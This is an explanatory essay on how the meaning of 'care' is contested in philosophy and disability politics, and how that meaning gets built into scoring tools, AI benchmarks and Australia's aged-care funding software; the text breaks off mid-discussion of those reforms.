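# Who defines "care" when AI systems are deployed, and how the definition is built in

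## What "care" means and why its definition is disputed

Care is the attention and help that people give to someone who needs it. In public policy, it also means services such as help with washing, dressing and eating for people who cannot manage alone because of age, illness or disability. Software now helps decide how many hours of these services a person gets, records whether visits happened, and sometimes talks to people in a caring tone. Every such system relies on a definition of care, even if nobody wrote it down, and experts disagree about what that definition should be.

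Suppose a woman of 86, Mrs Hall, lives alone. She cannot get in and out of the bath without help. She has fallen twice, so someone ought to be within earshot while she moves about in the morning. Since her husband died, she often goes days without a conversation. A nurse asked to describe her care would talk about her skin, the risk of another fall, and what a competent professional must do about both. An official who holds the budget would describe 45 minutes of personal care each morning at an hourly rate, and would probably have no budget line for conversation. Her daughter would want to know whether the person who comes is kind and is the same person who came last week. A company selling a chatbot would offer conversation at any hour and might well call that care too. Green (2026) observed in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that technology companies are adopting the word.

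None of the four is obviously misusing the word. In *What future for care?*, Beresford (2008) separated three everyday meanings of "care": feeling concern or interest, looking after someone, and feeling affection. A person can easily care in one sense but not another. The daughter may love her mother but live 300 miles away, and the worker who does the washing may feel nothing in particular.

### The main accounts of care

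Much of the philosophical work on what "care" means comes from the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s. It starts from relationships and dependence, while older theories start from rules or consequences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, care ethicists most often treat care as a practice or a virtue. They disagree widely about what it includes.

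Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto proposed the widest definition in 1990. They call care a "species activity", part of what makes people human. It covers whatever people do to "maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'", with the aim of making life there as good as it can be (quoted on the website Stimpunks). That "world" includes our bodies, our selves and our environment. The definition covers all three of Mrs Hall's needs, as well as fixing the rail beside her bath. Critics, including the philosopher Virginia Held, have found it too broad. Tronto answers that narrower kinds of care nest inside the wide one, just as washing hospital sheets is part of getting patients well.

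Fisher and Tronto also divided care into four phases. Tronto later matched each phase to a moral quality, then added a fifth phase for democratic societies.

| Phase | What happens | Moral quality |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices an unmet need | Attentiveness |
| Caring for (earlier, "taking care of") | Someone takes responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence |
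| Care-receiving | The person or thing responds, and someone judges from the response whether the care was adequate | Responsiveness |
| Caring with | Citizens share out care in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom | Plurality, communication, trust, respect, solidarity |

Distinguishing the phases is useful because different people often carry them out. A neighbour notices that Mrs Hall has stopped bathing, the council accepts responsibility, an agency worker washes her, and quite possibly nobody finds out how she responded. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, reads Tronto as measuring care by how well the phases fit together, which allows for care that is patchy or merely good enough.

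Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, set a more demanding standard in *Caring* (1984). The carer is engrossed in the other person, and her energy shifts towards that person's projects. The other person must also recognise the care, so W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W does. Noddings acknowledged that it sounds odd to make one person's caring depend on another's reaction, but she compared it to teaching, which is complete only when somebody learns. A sincere helper whose help never reaches the other person may still say "I care", but on this view she is speaking elliptically, even if the failure is not her fault.

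One of the book's examples shows why Noddings insists on recognition. Two parents asked a school to move their exceptionally able daughter up a year. The staff smiled cordially and said they understood, but they were not listening, and the harder the parents tried to explain, the faster the staff smiled. Noddings complained more generally that the institutions founded to care for people turn many of them into "cases". An account of care based only on the helper's manner could not capture that complaint.

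Bennett objects that Noddings conflates "care" with "good care", which excludes care that is mediocre or goes unnoticed. People also sometimes pretend to feel cared for to spare the helper's feelings, and the helper cannot always tell. On the strict definition, even the most patient nurse is not in a caring relation with a man with advanced dementia who fights off every wash. Noddings does say that in such cases caring "has been only partly actualized", which concedes much of Bennett's point. Requiring recognition seems too strict as a condition for using the word "care". It works better as a reminder that most records of care lack evidence from the person receiving it.

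Clinicians and lawyers define care with little reference to feeling. In the common law of negligence, a professional who takes on a patient owes that patient a duty of care, and breaches it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession. It doesn't matter whether the professional is fond of the patient, and it mostly doesn't matter whether the patient felt looked after. Legislation can also entitle people to support. Morris (2001), in *Impairment and disability*, pointed out that British law gave disabled parents a right to "practical assistance in the home", and that researchers writing about these families tended not to mention it.

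Care can also be defined as a list of paid tasks. Beresford, writing about Britain, described services that had come to treat care as getting people up and putting them to bed, dressing them, feeding them and helping them use the toilet, with perhaps some cleaning and shopping. The people who used these services spoke of a succession of "strangers" in their homes. Such a list leaves out the skill it takes to wash another adult without humiliating them. But tasks are much easier to put in a contract than kindness is. An agency can price a task, an inspector can check it, and Mrs Hall can complain if nobody did it.

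### The objection to the word itself

All of these accounts assume that more care is desirable, but many disabled people have rejected that assumption. Beresford observed that few of us want other people to "care for" us, because the phrase implies dependence, and models of caring for adults borrow heavily from the way people look after children. In a passage that appears in Left Unity's *Recognising the tensions and contradictions surrounding the ‘Crisis within Social Care’*, Morris argued more bluntly that nobody can have care and empowerment together, because in the later twentieth century caring for people came to mean taking responsibility for them, and others then assumed that those people could not make choices.

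The movement prefers the word "assistance", which differs from "care" in meaning as well as tone. Morris defines independence as having control over how help is given, which has little to do with performing every task oneself. A disabled mother whose child helps with her shoes has not swapped roles with the child. In Britain, one group of people living in a residential home negotiated cash from their local authorities in place of services, moved out, and hired assistants whom they directed. Arrangements like theirs were the forerunners of what Britain now calls direct payments.

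Finkelstein (1998), in *Re-thinking Care in a Society Providing Equal Opportunities for All*, traced the confusion to the time before professional services, when families and neighbours did not distinguish between caring for people they deemed unable to manage and supporting people who could manage with assistance. If this is right, much of the anger about "care" comes from people who needed support but were cared for as if they could not manage.

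"Assistance" describes Mrs Hall's bath well, because she knows how she wants it done and can say so. It describes company less well, since she can hire someone to sit with her but cannot direct that person to like her. Beresford, who concluded that the term "care" was outdated, also reported a study in which people using specialist palliative care social work valued warmth, empathy and being listened to. The objection is therefore strongest against care that means one adult taking charge of another. It does not apply to much of what Noddings wanted from care, whatever name is used.

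### What kind of disagreement this is

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) distinguishes two kinds of dispute. People who disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera know what would settle the question, but those who disagree about whether it is a work of art disagree about how to use the term. This distinction helps to sort the arguments about Mrs Hall.

Some disputes about care come from factual error, as when the log records a worker arriving at eight but nobody came. Others come from ambiguity. "Her daughter cares for her" can be true if it means affection and false if it means bathing, and the argument ends as soon as somebody asks which is meant. Vagueness causes others. If a visit must include "some conversation", nobody can say whether two minutes is enough, but the parties could pick a number and most would accept it. Even when the official and the daughter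 agree on every fact and on what their words mean, they can still disagree about whether company belongs in the mother's care and how much it should weigh against washing.

Gallie thought that certain concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, produce endless disputes of this kind. Argument cannot resolve these disputes, yet "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them. He illustrates this with an imaginary bowling game that has no points or judges, where the side that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs is the right way to play.

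Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and care meets the first four fairly easily. First, the concept must be appraisive, meaning that it credits someone with a valued achievement. Saying that a nurse really cared for a patient is praise. Second, the achievement must be internally complex. Mrs Hall's care has at least three parts, each involving both feeling and doing. Third, people must be able to describe the achievement in rival ways that rank its parts differently, as the nurse and the daughter do. Fourth, the concept must be open, meaning that changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement in ways no one could have specified beforehand. Few people designing services for residents of institutions in 1950 would have predicted that some of those residents would one day employ their own staff.

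The next condition is that each party knows others contest its use, has some grasp of their criteria, and maintains its own use against theirs. Morris and Noddings plainly meet it, but an official can apply the budget schedule's "45 minutes, personal care" for years without thinking of it as a position in an argument, and a computer program that applies the same schedule has no awareness of rival uses. People who write and campaign about care contest its meaning, but the dispute is much less visible when someone fills in a form.

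Gallie added two conditions to separate contested concepts from what the paper calls "radically confused" ones, where the parties unknowingly use one word for two different concepts. All sides must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition keeps the exemplar's achievement alive and develops it as well as possible.

It is hard to find an exemplar for care. The natural candidate is a parent looking after a child, and Noddings does ground the ethics of caring in memories of being cared for. But the disability movement objects that this is the wrong model for adults. Finkelstein's distinction between caring and supporting even suggests that "care" might be one of the radically confused cases, a word for two activities that ought to have separate names. Still, Gallie admitted that none of the paper's own examples fits the conditions exactly,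 and allowed democracy a loose family of traditions as its exemplar. Care would probably qualify if its exemplar could be similarly loose, such as people meeting one another's needs, in families and outside them.

There is a decent case that competition over the meaning of care improves care itself. Critics who rejected the prevailing meaning did much to bring about services that give people control over their help. Gallie also warned that such a contest can do too much harm, which may be true for someone waiting for a bath while agencies dispute whose job it is.

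Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates. "Neglectful" describes what happened and condemns it, whereas a thin concept such as "wrong" only condemns. Thickness is easy to confuse with contestedness, but a thick concept need not be contested. Nor is "care" thick in every use, since "care worker" simply names a job. Tronto insisted that her own concept of care should apply to bad care as well as good, partly because of cases like one the philosopher Uma Narayan described in 1995, in which British colonial rule in India was presented to the public at home as care for the people it ruled.

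Where "caring" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates, philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, a list of observable behaviours might capture the descriptive part and leave people to add the approval. John McDowell argued that this fails for at least some evaluative concepts, because a person who did not share the evaluative outlook could not work out which new cases belong. For example, two workers might each spend 40 minutes washing Mrs Hall, while one of them talks over her head to a colleague throughout. Time spent does not distinguish them. Someone could add "does not talk over the client" to the list, but another case would then arise that the list did not cover. This difficulty persists for any operational definition, meaning the exact procedure by which a system decides whether a concept applies.

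The distinction between a concept and a conception also affects who decides what care means. In 1972 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined telling his children not to treat people unfairly. He had some examples in mind, but he meant his children to be guided by fairness itself, and he was ready to learn from them that an example was mistaken. He was appealing to the concept of fairness. If he had told them to settle every hard case by Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception, which is one particular account of what fairness requires. A worker told to "see that Mrs Hall gets proper care" has to develop a conception of care and answer for it. If the worker is instead told to deliver 45 minutes of listed tasks, whoever wrote the list has already chosen the conception.

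### Discovered or chosen?

There may be no correct conception for the writer of that list to find. Gallie began with three things a philosopher might do about a disputed term: discover a meaning that everyone can accept, propose one for people to adopt, or explain why the dispute is bound to continue. He took up the last, which leaves open how to choose a definition when a service needs one by a deadline.

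In a 2000 paper on gender and race, the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger set aside what people ordinarily mean by these words and asked what the point of having them is, and which concepts would best serve legitimate purposes. She later called this ameliorative analysis. Applying it to care means asking what we need a concept of care for, and the answer may differ between a court hearing a negligence claim and a council allocating home help.

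The disability movement had already done something similar with a related word. Morris explains that British activists chose to use "impairment" for a feature of someone's body or mind and "disability" for the barriers that society puts in that person's way. The choice had practical effects. A government survey had asked people what complaint caused their difficulty in holding, gripping or turning things. Mike Oliver, a disabled academic, rewrote the question to ask what defects in the design of jars, bottles and tins caused the difficulty. Both questions concern the same difficulty, but their answers point to different remedies. Even supporters took time to settle into the new usage. Morris used "disability" in both senses in a 1991 book and had stopped by 1996.

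When people argue about what counts as care, they are often disagreeing about how to use the word without realising it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell described this kind of exchange in 2013 and called it a metalinguistic negotiation. For example, two callers to a sports programme dispute whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. They agree that Secretariat was a horse and on how fast he ran, but each is pressing for a different way of using "athlete". The daughter and the official are doing the same thing when she says that sitting with Mrs Hall is care and he replies that it is befriending. If the council pays for care but not for befriending, the outcome determines whether anyone comes to sit with Mrs Hall.

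A realist will object that this makes the choice of definition sound too free. Some definitions get care wrong even if they serve somebody's purpose, as the colonial case shows. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose work Bennett discusses, gives another example, in which a person waters a plant from a glass of clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. The person meant well but killed the plant. Bennett doubts that the example carries over to people, who can gain something just from seeing that another person means well, but accepts its main lesson that good intentions are not enough. The realist can also object that purposes may be bad ones. If the official's purpose is to spend less, a definition that leaves out company serves it well. Haslanger rules this out by referring to legitimate purposes, but that means accepting that purposes themselves can be mistaken, which is most of the realist's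 point.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Bennett distinguishes a descriptive definition, which reports how people use a word, from a stipulative one, which fixes a new meaning, and an explicative one, which keeps the existing meaning and adds to it. Definitions of care in philosophy are often explicative, and a public service probably needs an explicative one too. Existing use and the facts about what people need rule out some definitions. A definition of care is bad if it lets a worker leave Mrs Hall unwashed and frightened and record the visit as complete, whatever its designers intended. It is harder to decide whether an hour of company should count alongside the washing. The meaning of the word does not settle this, so somebody has to choose, and Mrs Hall and the official may have good reasons for choosing differently.

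## How a definition of care becomes part of a system

When a council buys software for home care, people usually define care piecemeal while doing other jobs, such as drafting a form, picking a column in a database or agreeing a price with a supplier, rather than in a meeting held to decide it. Once the software is running, the definition may be spread across a dozen documents and a few people's memories, with nobody able to state it.

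Political scientists have long had a similar problem with democracy, which they want to measure even though the idea is also disputed. Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a framework in *Measurement Validity* (2002) for separating arguments about an idea from arguments about how to measure it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted it for AI in *Position* (2025). Their running example is a measure of how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups, but the framework also applies to care fairly easily.

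### Four levels between an idea and a number

The framework starts from the background concept, which is all the meanings people attach to a word. For care, this includes everything the nurse, the official, the daughter and the chatbot company had in mind when they described Mrs Hall's needs. Nobody decides the background concept, and records of it are scattered across philosophy books, court judgments and campaign leaflets.

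The systematized concept is an explicit definition that selects some of those meanings and ties them to observable things. Wallach and colleagues first defined demeaning text as text that threatens people's security or dignity. They found this still too loose, so they narrowed it to particular language patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and specified that the occurrences should be added up. A definition of care could be "the help a person needs from someone else with washing, dressing, eating and moving about, plus the hours when it is unsafe to leave them alone". In a public service, legislators, senior officials and the clinicians they consult usually choose the definition, and a statute or policy paper records it. In AI development there may be no record, because researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the measuring tool.

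The operational definition of care is the measurement instrument, which includes the questionnaire, the guidance for filling it in, any trained model and the formula that combines the answers. Form designers, programmers, data scientists and suppliers make most of the decisions about it. The record of their decisions can be extremely detailed, because code has to specify everything, but few people outside the project can read it, and a supplier may keep it confidential.

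The last level is the individual measurement. An assessor visits Mrs Hall and enters a 3 for bodily help, and the software returns a total. The assessor decides only which of the permitted answers fits her. This level is probably the best recorded, because the number goes into Mrs Hall's file and may stay there for years, but she can learn very little from it about which definition of care was applied to her.

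The work doesn't always follow this order. Wallach and colleagues note that people often go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. Suppose an assessor needs 20 minutes to judge whether Mrs Hall is safe alone, and a manager replaces that judgement with a count of her falls in the past year. The manager has changed the definition of supervision, quite possibly without going back to the policy paper.

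The main benefit of writing down the systematized concept is that more people can argue with it. In the demeaning-text example, disabled people who can see the list of patterns might object that it omits calling them "inspirational", and they don't need to read code to do so. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, had only loose definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas, including about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype.

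Even a short definition can conceal a choice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), that hate speech can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A filter built on the first, narrower meaning would let through much of what a filter built on the second would catch. Someone who knew only that the filter was "95% accurate" could not tell which meaning its builders had used.

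### Where the choice can sit

The instrument has many parts, and any of them can contain a piece of the definition. The table shows eight places where one of Mrs Hall's needs, company, could be left out. All the entries are invented.

| Place | What someone decides there | How company could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which facts the assessor collects | The form has no question about company |
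| Discarded answers | Which answers enter the calculation | The assessor types "goes days without a conversation" into a notes box that the software ignores |
| Target | What a trained model predicts | The model predicts hospital admission, so loneliness counts only as far as it predicts admission |
| Labels | Who marks past cases as high or low need | Nurses with instructions to look for physical risk mark cases like hers as low |
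| Weights | How much each answer counts | Company has a weight of zero |
| Threshold | What total earns a larger package | Company counts, but the cut-off sits just above her total |
| Screen | What staff see | Staff see "standard package" and none of the scores behind it |
| Purchasing contract | What the supplier must build, and the price of changes | A new question costs extra, so the council waits for the contract to end |

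Some of these are much easier to find than others. Anyone who obtains the formula can see a weight of zero and ask about it, whereas a question that nobody put on the form leaves no trace in the data. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan describe an American system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was accurate, but the form had no field for the amputation, and a human decision-maker would have seen at once that the result was absurd.

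The choice of labellers can matter as much as the choice of questions. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider linguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers, who are cheapest but may need more training. A team labelling old case files for "care need" would similarly choose between nurses, people who have received home help, and whoever is available within the budget. The three groups would probably not all mark Mrs Hall's file the same way. For chatbots, part of the definition may also come from written principles that the company uses in training, which a later section discusses.

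### Rules written by hand and rules learned from data

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three kinds of automation, and each takes its definition from a different source. In the oldest kind, people agree on rules and programmers translate them into software. A points system for home care works this way. A later section describes one set of fixed rules in Australia. The criteria and weights can be read, at least in principle, and the software applies them identically to everyone. But policies are often vague. If a policy promises extra help to people who "cannot safely be left alone", a programmer has to turn "safely" into something a computer can check. When programmers fill such gaps with their own judgement, they in effect take over the authority to define the policy.

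Another kind of automation trains a model to reproduce people's past decisions. Nobody writes a definition of care, so the model learns whatever the earlier assessors did, including habits that no council would put in a policy paper. If assessors gave fewer hours to people with a daughter nearby, the model will probably do the same, and its output may look more objective than theirs did. It can also match their decisions by relying on the wrong evidence. The textbook's example is an essay-marking program that agrees with teachers fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which is a poor check on whether the essay makes sense. Similarly, if long case notes tend to go with large care packages, a care model might give larger packages to people with longer notes.

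In the third kind, which the textbook calls predictive optimization, someone chooses a target outcome, such as admission to hospital within a year. Fitting a model to data then determines which facts predict that outcome and how much weight each one gets. People no longer argue about how much washing should count relative to supervision, because the weights come from the data. They should instead argue about whether the purpose of home care is to keep people out of hospital. Anything else the council wants from home care is left out unless the target includes it.

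The person choosing the target may be a data scientist working with a limited set of data columns. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven in health care and eight in education, about how they pick targets to represent concepts such as "healthcare need". The interviewees mostly tried out the data they already had and adjusted it until it seemed good enough, whereas textbooks on measurement recommend defining the concept first and then collecting data to fit.

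One researcher interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to predict health complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict from the available data, so the researcher switched to kidney function. The project's definition of "complications" had changed because one kind was easier to predict. The researcher was only demonstrating a method and said that a clinical project would call for more caution. Still, Guerdan and colleagues found that interviewees generally tended to be flexible about validity, meaning whether the target captured the idea, and stricter about predictive performance. One used a fixed cut-off on a standard accuracy score to decide whether a project should go ahead. Validity has no comparable single number, which probably makes it easier to compromise on.

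The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it is weak evidence of how common any of this is. It also included people who worked more carefully. A data scientist in animal health went back and forth with vets 20 or 30 times to agree on what counted as a disease. Another abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease because the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor.

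### A worked example with two people

The weights in a scoring system can decide who gets more care. In this invented example, a council scores applicants from 0 to 10 on their need for bodily help, supervision and company. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and gives a larger care package to anyone whose total reaches 5. Person A has severe arthritis and needs a lot of help with washing and dressing, but is safe alone and has plenty of visitors. Person B has dementia and can wash with some prompting, but wanders off and sees almost nobody.

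| | Bodily help | Supervision | Company | Total with weights 0.8 / 0.2 / 0 | Total with weights 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Person B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6.0, and A gets the larger package. With the second set, B's total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.6, and B gets it instead. The people, the assessor's answers and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the difference in who gets more help comes only from the weights.

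The weights on the other two needs also matter. If the council ignores company and divides the weight between them, A scores higher only if bodily help gets more than 0.6, and at exactly 0.6 both people score 5.0. If the council instead keeps the weights that favour A and lowers the threshold to 4, both people qualify and the bill goes up. A council short of money will therefore argue about the threshold, where the cost is obvious, and may never discuss the weights.

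The arithmetic does not show which weights are right. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose justifying a metric by first asking what the concept is for in this setting and choosing a conception that serves that purpose, then breaking the conception into attributes and weighting them accordingly. If the council's score exists to share out the time of workers who wash and dress people, weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 are defensible. They are much harder to defend if the purpose is to let people live safely at home, since B is the one who might walk out at night.

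The council might try to avoid the problem by publishing the three scores separately, with no total. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp consider a similar proposal to report every available measure of fairness and let readers judge. They reply that somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and needs to know which measure matters most to do so. Likewise, if the council can afford only one larger package, an official comparing 7, 2, 1 with 3, 8, 6 will still have to weigh the needs in their head.

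### Testing a measure of care need

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) divides it into seven aspects. Two of these are whether the results look plausible and whether they support what researchers already believe about the concept, but the other five are more useful for evaluating measures of care.

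A measure has content validity if it covers the substance of the concept. No single formula is likely to cover a contested concept completely, so Jacobs and Wallach ask designers at least to state which understanding they are using. The weights that favour A would work reasonably well as a measure of "need for hands-on help" but badly as a measure of "care need", so a more accurate label would remove part of the problem. Adding up scores also lets low need in one area offset high need in another. Someone with 10 for supervision and 0 for everything else would total 2.0 on those weights, even though it would be unsafe to leave that person alone. A rule that used each person's highest score would put this person, A and B all over the threshold.

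Convergent validity means agreement with other, already validated measures of the same concept. The council could ask experienced nurses to assess 100 applicants independently, using an established method, and compare the results with the formula's. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, because if both methods leave out company, they will agree about Mrs Hall and both miss the same thing.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it shouldn't. A care-need score, for example, should not rise because an articulate son attended the assessment. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who raised this problem with using length of hospital stay to measure how ill patients are. A patient can spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. The cost of past treatment is a similarly flawed proxy for need, because it also depends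 on how easily someone could get treatment. A later section describes what happened when American health systems relied on it.

For Jacobs and Wallach, a measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the concept and that its designers did not build in. This is easy to confuse with ordinary accuracy. A model trained to forecast spending may do so extremely well for people it has never seen, but that shows only that it can predict spending. If a score measures need for care, people with high scores who receive no extra help should have more falls at home, for example, or more relatives who give up jobs to look after them. If they don't, the score is probably measuring something else.

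Consequential validity covers what happens when people use the measure. This is part of validity because using a social measure can change the thing it measures. When American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers began to teach to the test, and the scores became a worse guide to teaching. In home care, families might learn which answers earn more hours and coach their parents before the assessor arrives. A council can't check for this before launch, so somebody has to keep checking afterwards.

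### Choosing a measure as an act of governance

Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that choosing a measure is an act of governance. Every measure rests on assumptions, and building one into a system is a decision that reflects somebody's values. Such decisions settle who belongs in which category and who gets what, which is what governing bodies do. The choice usually happens out of sight, and the people making it may think of it as engineering. Jacobs adds that the effects feed back. Once a council has used its care-need score for a few years, officials may come to mean the score when they say "need", and they will plan next year's staffing around it.

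Mathematics can make such decisions harder to see. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a score of this kind cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Choosing between the standards means deciding which kind of unfairness is worse, but defendants cannot easily join an argument about error rates. Mrs Hall would have much the same difficulty joining a dispute over whether bodily help should have a weight of 0.8 or 0.4.

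Jacobs's argument seems right about the effects of these choices, but not everyone who makes one has the authority to define care. Authority here means recognised power, and a programmer who guesses what "safely" means has power that nobody recognised or perhaps even noticed. Policy made without computers can also be opaque. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how American authorities allocate housing assistance. The rules, which people had worked out by hand, put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, and the authorities rarely explained why. Someone building a predictive model would at least have had to name a target, though whether the people affected ever hear what the target is depends on the institution.

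### How often AI tests define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how often AI researchers define what they measure, though it covers benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, and not care services. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the idea had many possible definitions or no clear one. One example was "harmlessness", which is about as close as these tests come to care. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity (that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

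*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises the review by saying that more than half of the benchmarks rest on contested definitions or none. About 22% had no definition and roughly another 37% had a contested one, for a total of about 59%. The paper concludes that the lack of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". It also warns that once a score becomes a standard, people accept it as the truth about what counts as safe or toxic, and whoever produced it gains influence.

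"Largely useless" is stronger than these numbers justify, because the 59% combines benchmarks that give no definition with benchmarks whose definition is contested. Designers could have fixed a missing definition, but a contested one may be the best anyone can do with an idea like harmlessness, provided the benchmark states which version it uses. The exact percentages should also be read with some caution, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

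In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly did. Safety tests meant to measure the same concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

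One widely reported bias test, BBQ, turned out to have more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may be bad at reasoning, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

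Two sound safety tests can disagree because their designers had different ideas of safety, much as a nurse and a daughter could both assess Mrs Hall carefully and rank her needs differently. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests they discuss are badly made. But many designers never wrote down precisely which idea of safety they had in mind, which makes it difficult to tell a faulty test from a difference of opinion.

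## The views that governments or care professionals should set the definition

Governments and care professionals have the most established claims to decide what a system counts as care. Governments pay for much of the care and write the rules about who gets it. Nurses, social workers and other assessors meet people and judge what they need. In most public services, both already have some authority to define care. Software makes it harder to leave vague how that authority is divided, because a program has to return a result even when the assessor thinks the rule is wrong for a particular person.

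### The case for governments

Australia's minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has plainly stated much of the case for governments setting the definition. Since November 2025, the country's home-care programme has used software to determine how much funding each older person gets by applying fixed rules to the answers an assessor enters. A later section covers the dispute over this system.

The argument starts from the fact that public money is limited. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), Rae said that the old system had left about A$4 billion unspent in people's accounts because it gave some of them too much, money that could have paid for other people's care. The figure is weaker evidence than he suggested, because money can also go unspent when nobody is available to do the work. The presenter read out a message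 from a listener whose 98-year-old mother had been assessed but could not find a provider. Still, the premise doesn't depend on the figure. If a council can pay for 1,000 hours of help a week, every extra hour for Mrs Hall comes from somebody else or from a bigger budget.

The next premise is that people with equal needs should get equal help. Suppose Mrs Hall gets four hours a week, and a woman in the next street with the same frailty gets ten because her assessor was more generous. Mrs Hall has a fair complaint, even if she can just about manage on four. Rae said that the rules "have to be the same for everyone". Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that Rae stressed the word "consistency" when he answered a question in parliament.

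But a uniform rule guarantees only that people with equal answers on the form get equal results. In the earlier example of a council scoring two applicants, both sets of weights were uniform, yet they gave the larger package to different people. Laura Davy, a policy researcher, objects in Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* that "consistency is not fairness", especially when people cannot see the standard and their needs don't fit its categories. Equal treatment is therefore a reason to adopt a uniform rule only to the extent that the rule tracks need. But even when the rule is poor, uniformity has the advantage that the same mistake recurs in every similar case, so officials can correct it for everyone once somebody finds it. Mistakes from hundreds of assessors' private habits are much harder to find.

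The last premise, that only an elected body can answer for the trade-off, probably matters most. Whether to spend an hour on washing or on company, or to spend more on home care and less on hospitals, depends on what people value. A nurse's training does not qualify her to settle that for everyone who pays. A minister at least has to defend the choice in public, and voters can remove the government. Rae's remark about consistency, for example, was a reply to Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, who had asked him whether the reforms were "robo aged care".

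This premise is stronger if care is an essentially contested concept, because no expert can then discover the correct conception, and a fair procedure for choosing one matters more. But the word "only" goes too far. Courts and professional regulators also hold people accountable for decisions about care, and voters can't easily use a general election to object to one weight in a formula. A more defensible claim would be that nobody else can answer for the whole budget at once, including to the people the service turned away.

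On this view, a public rule should define care, and officials should apply it to everyone alike. New Zealand has partly done this, by regulating the use of automation in welfare but not the definition of need. According to the New Zealand government's *Automated decision making in the welfare system*, since July 2023 legislation has let the welfare ministry automate its treatment of some child support payments, provided that it has an approved standard for automation and follows it.

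### Who sets the weights

A serious weakness in the case for governments is that legislators may vote for a phrase such as "assessed need" while officials or contractors choose the questions, weights and thresholds that determine how the phrase is applied. Voters cannot hold anyone to account for these choices if they never hear about them.

Early work on Australia's reforms shows how this can happen. In January 2020 the health department hired the consulting firm HealthConsult to develop options for assessing older people, sorting them into classes and funding their care. The firm's *Options for the assessment, classification and funding model* (2020) describes how it collected 53 guiding principles from four sources, reduced them to a set of criteria, and refined the criteria with department staff and outside groups. The consultants then used their judgement to cut 72 possible combinations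 to three, and department staff endorsed the shortlist.

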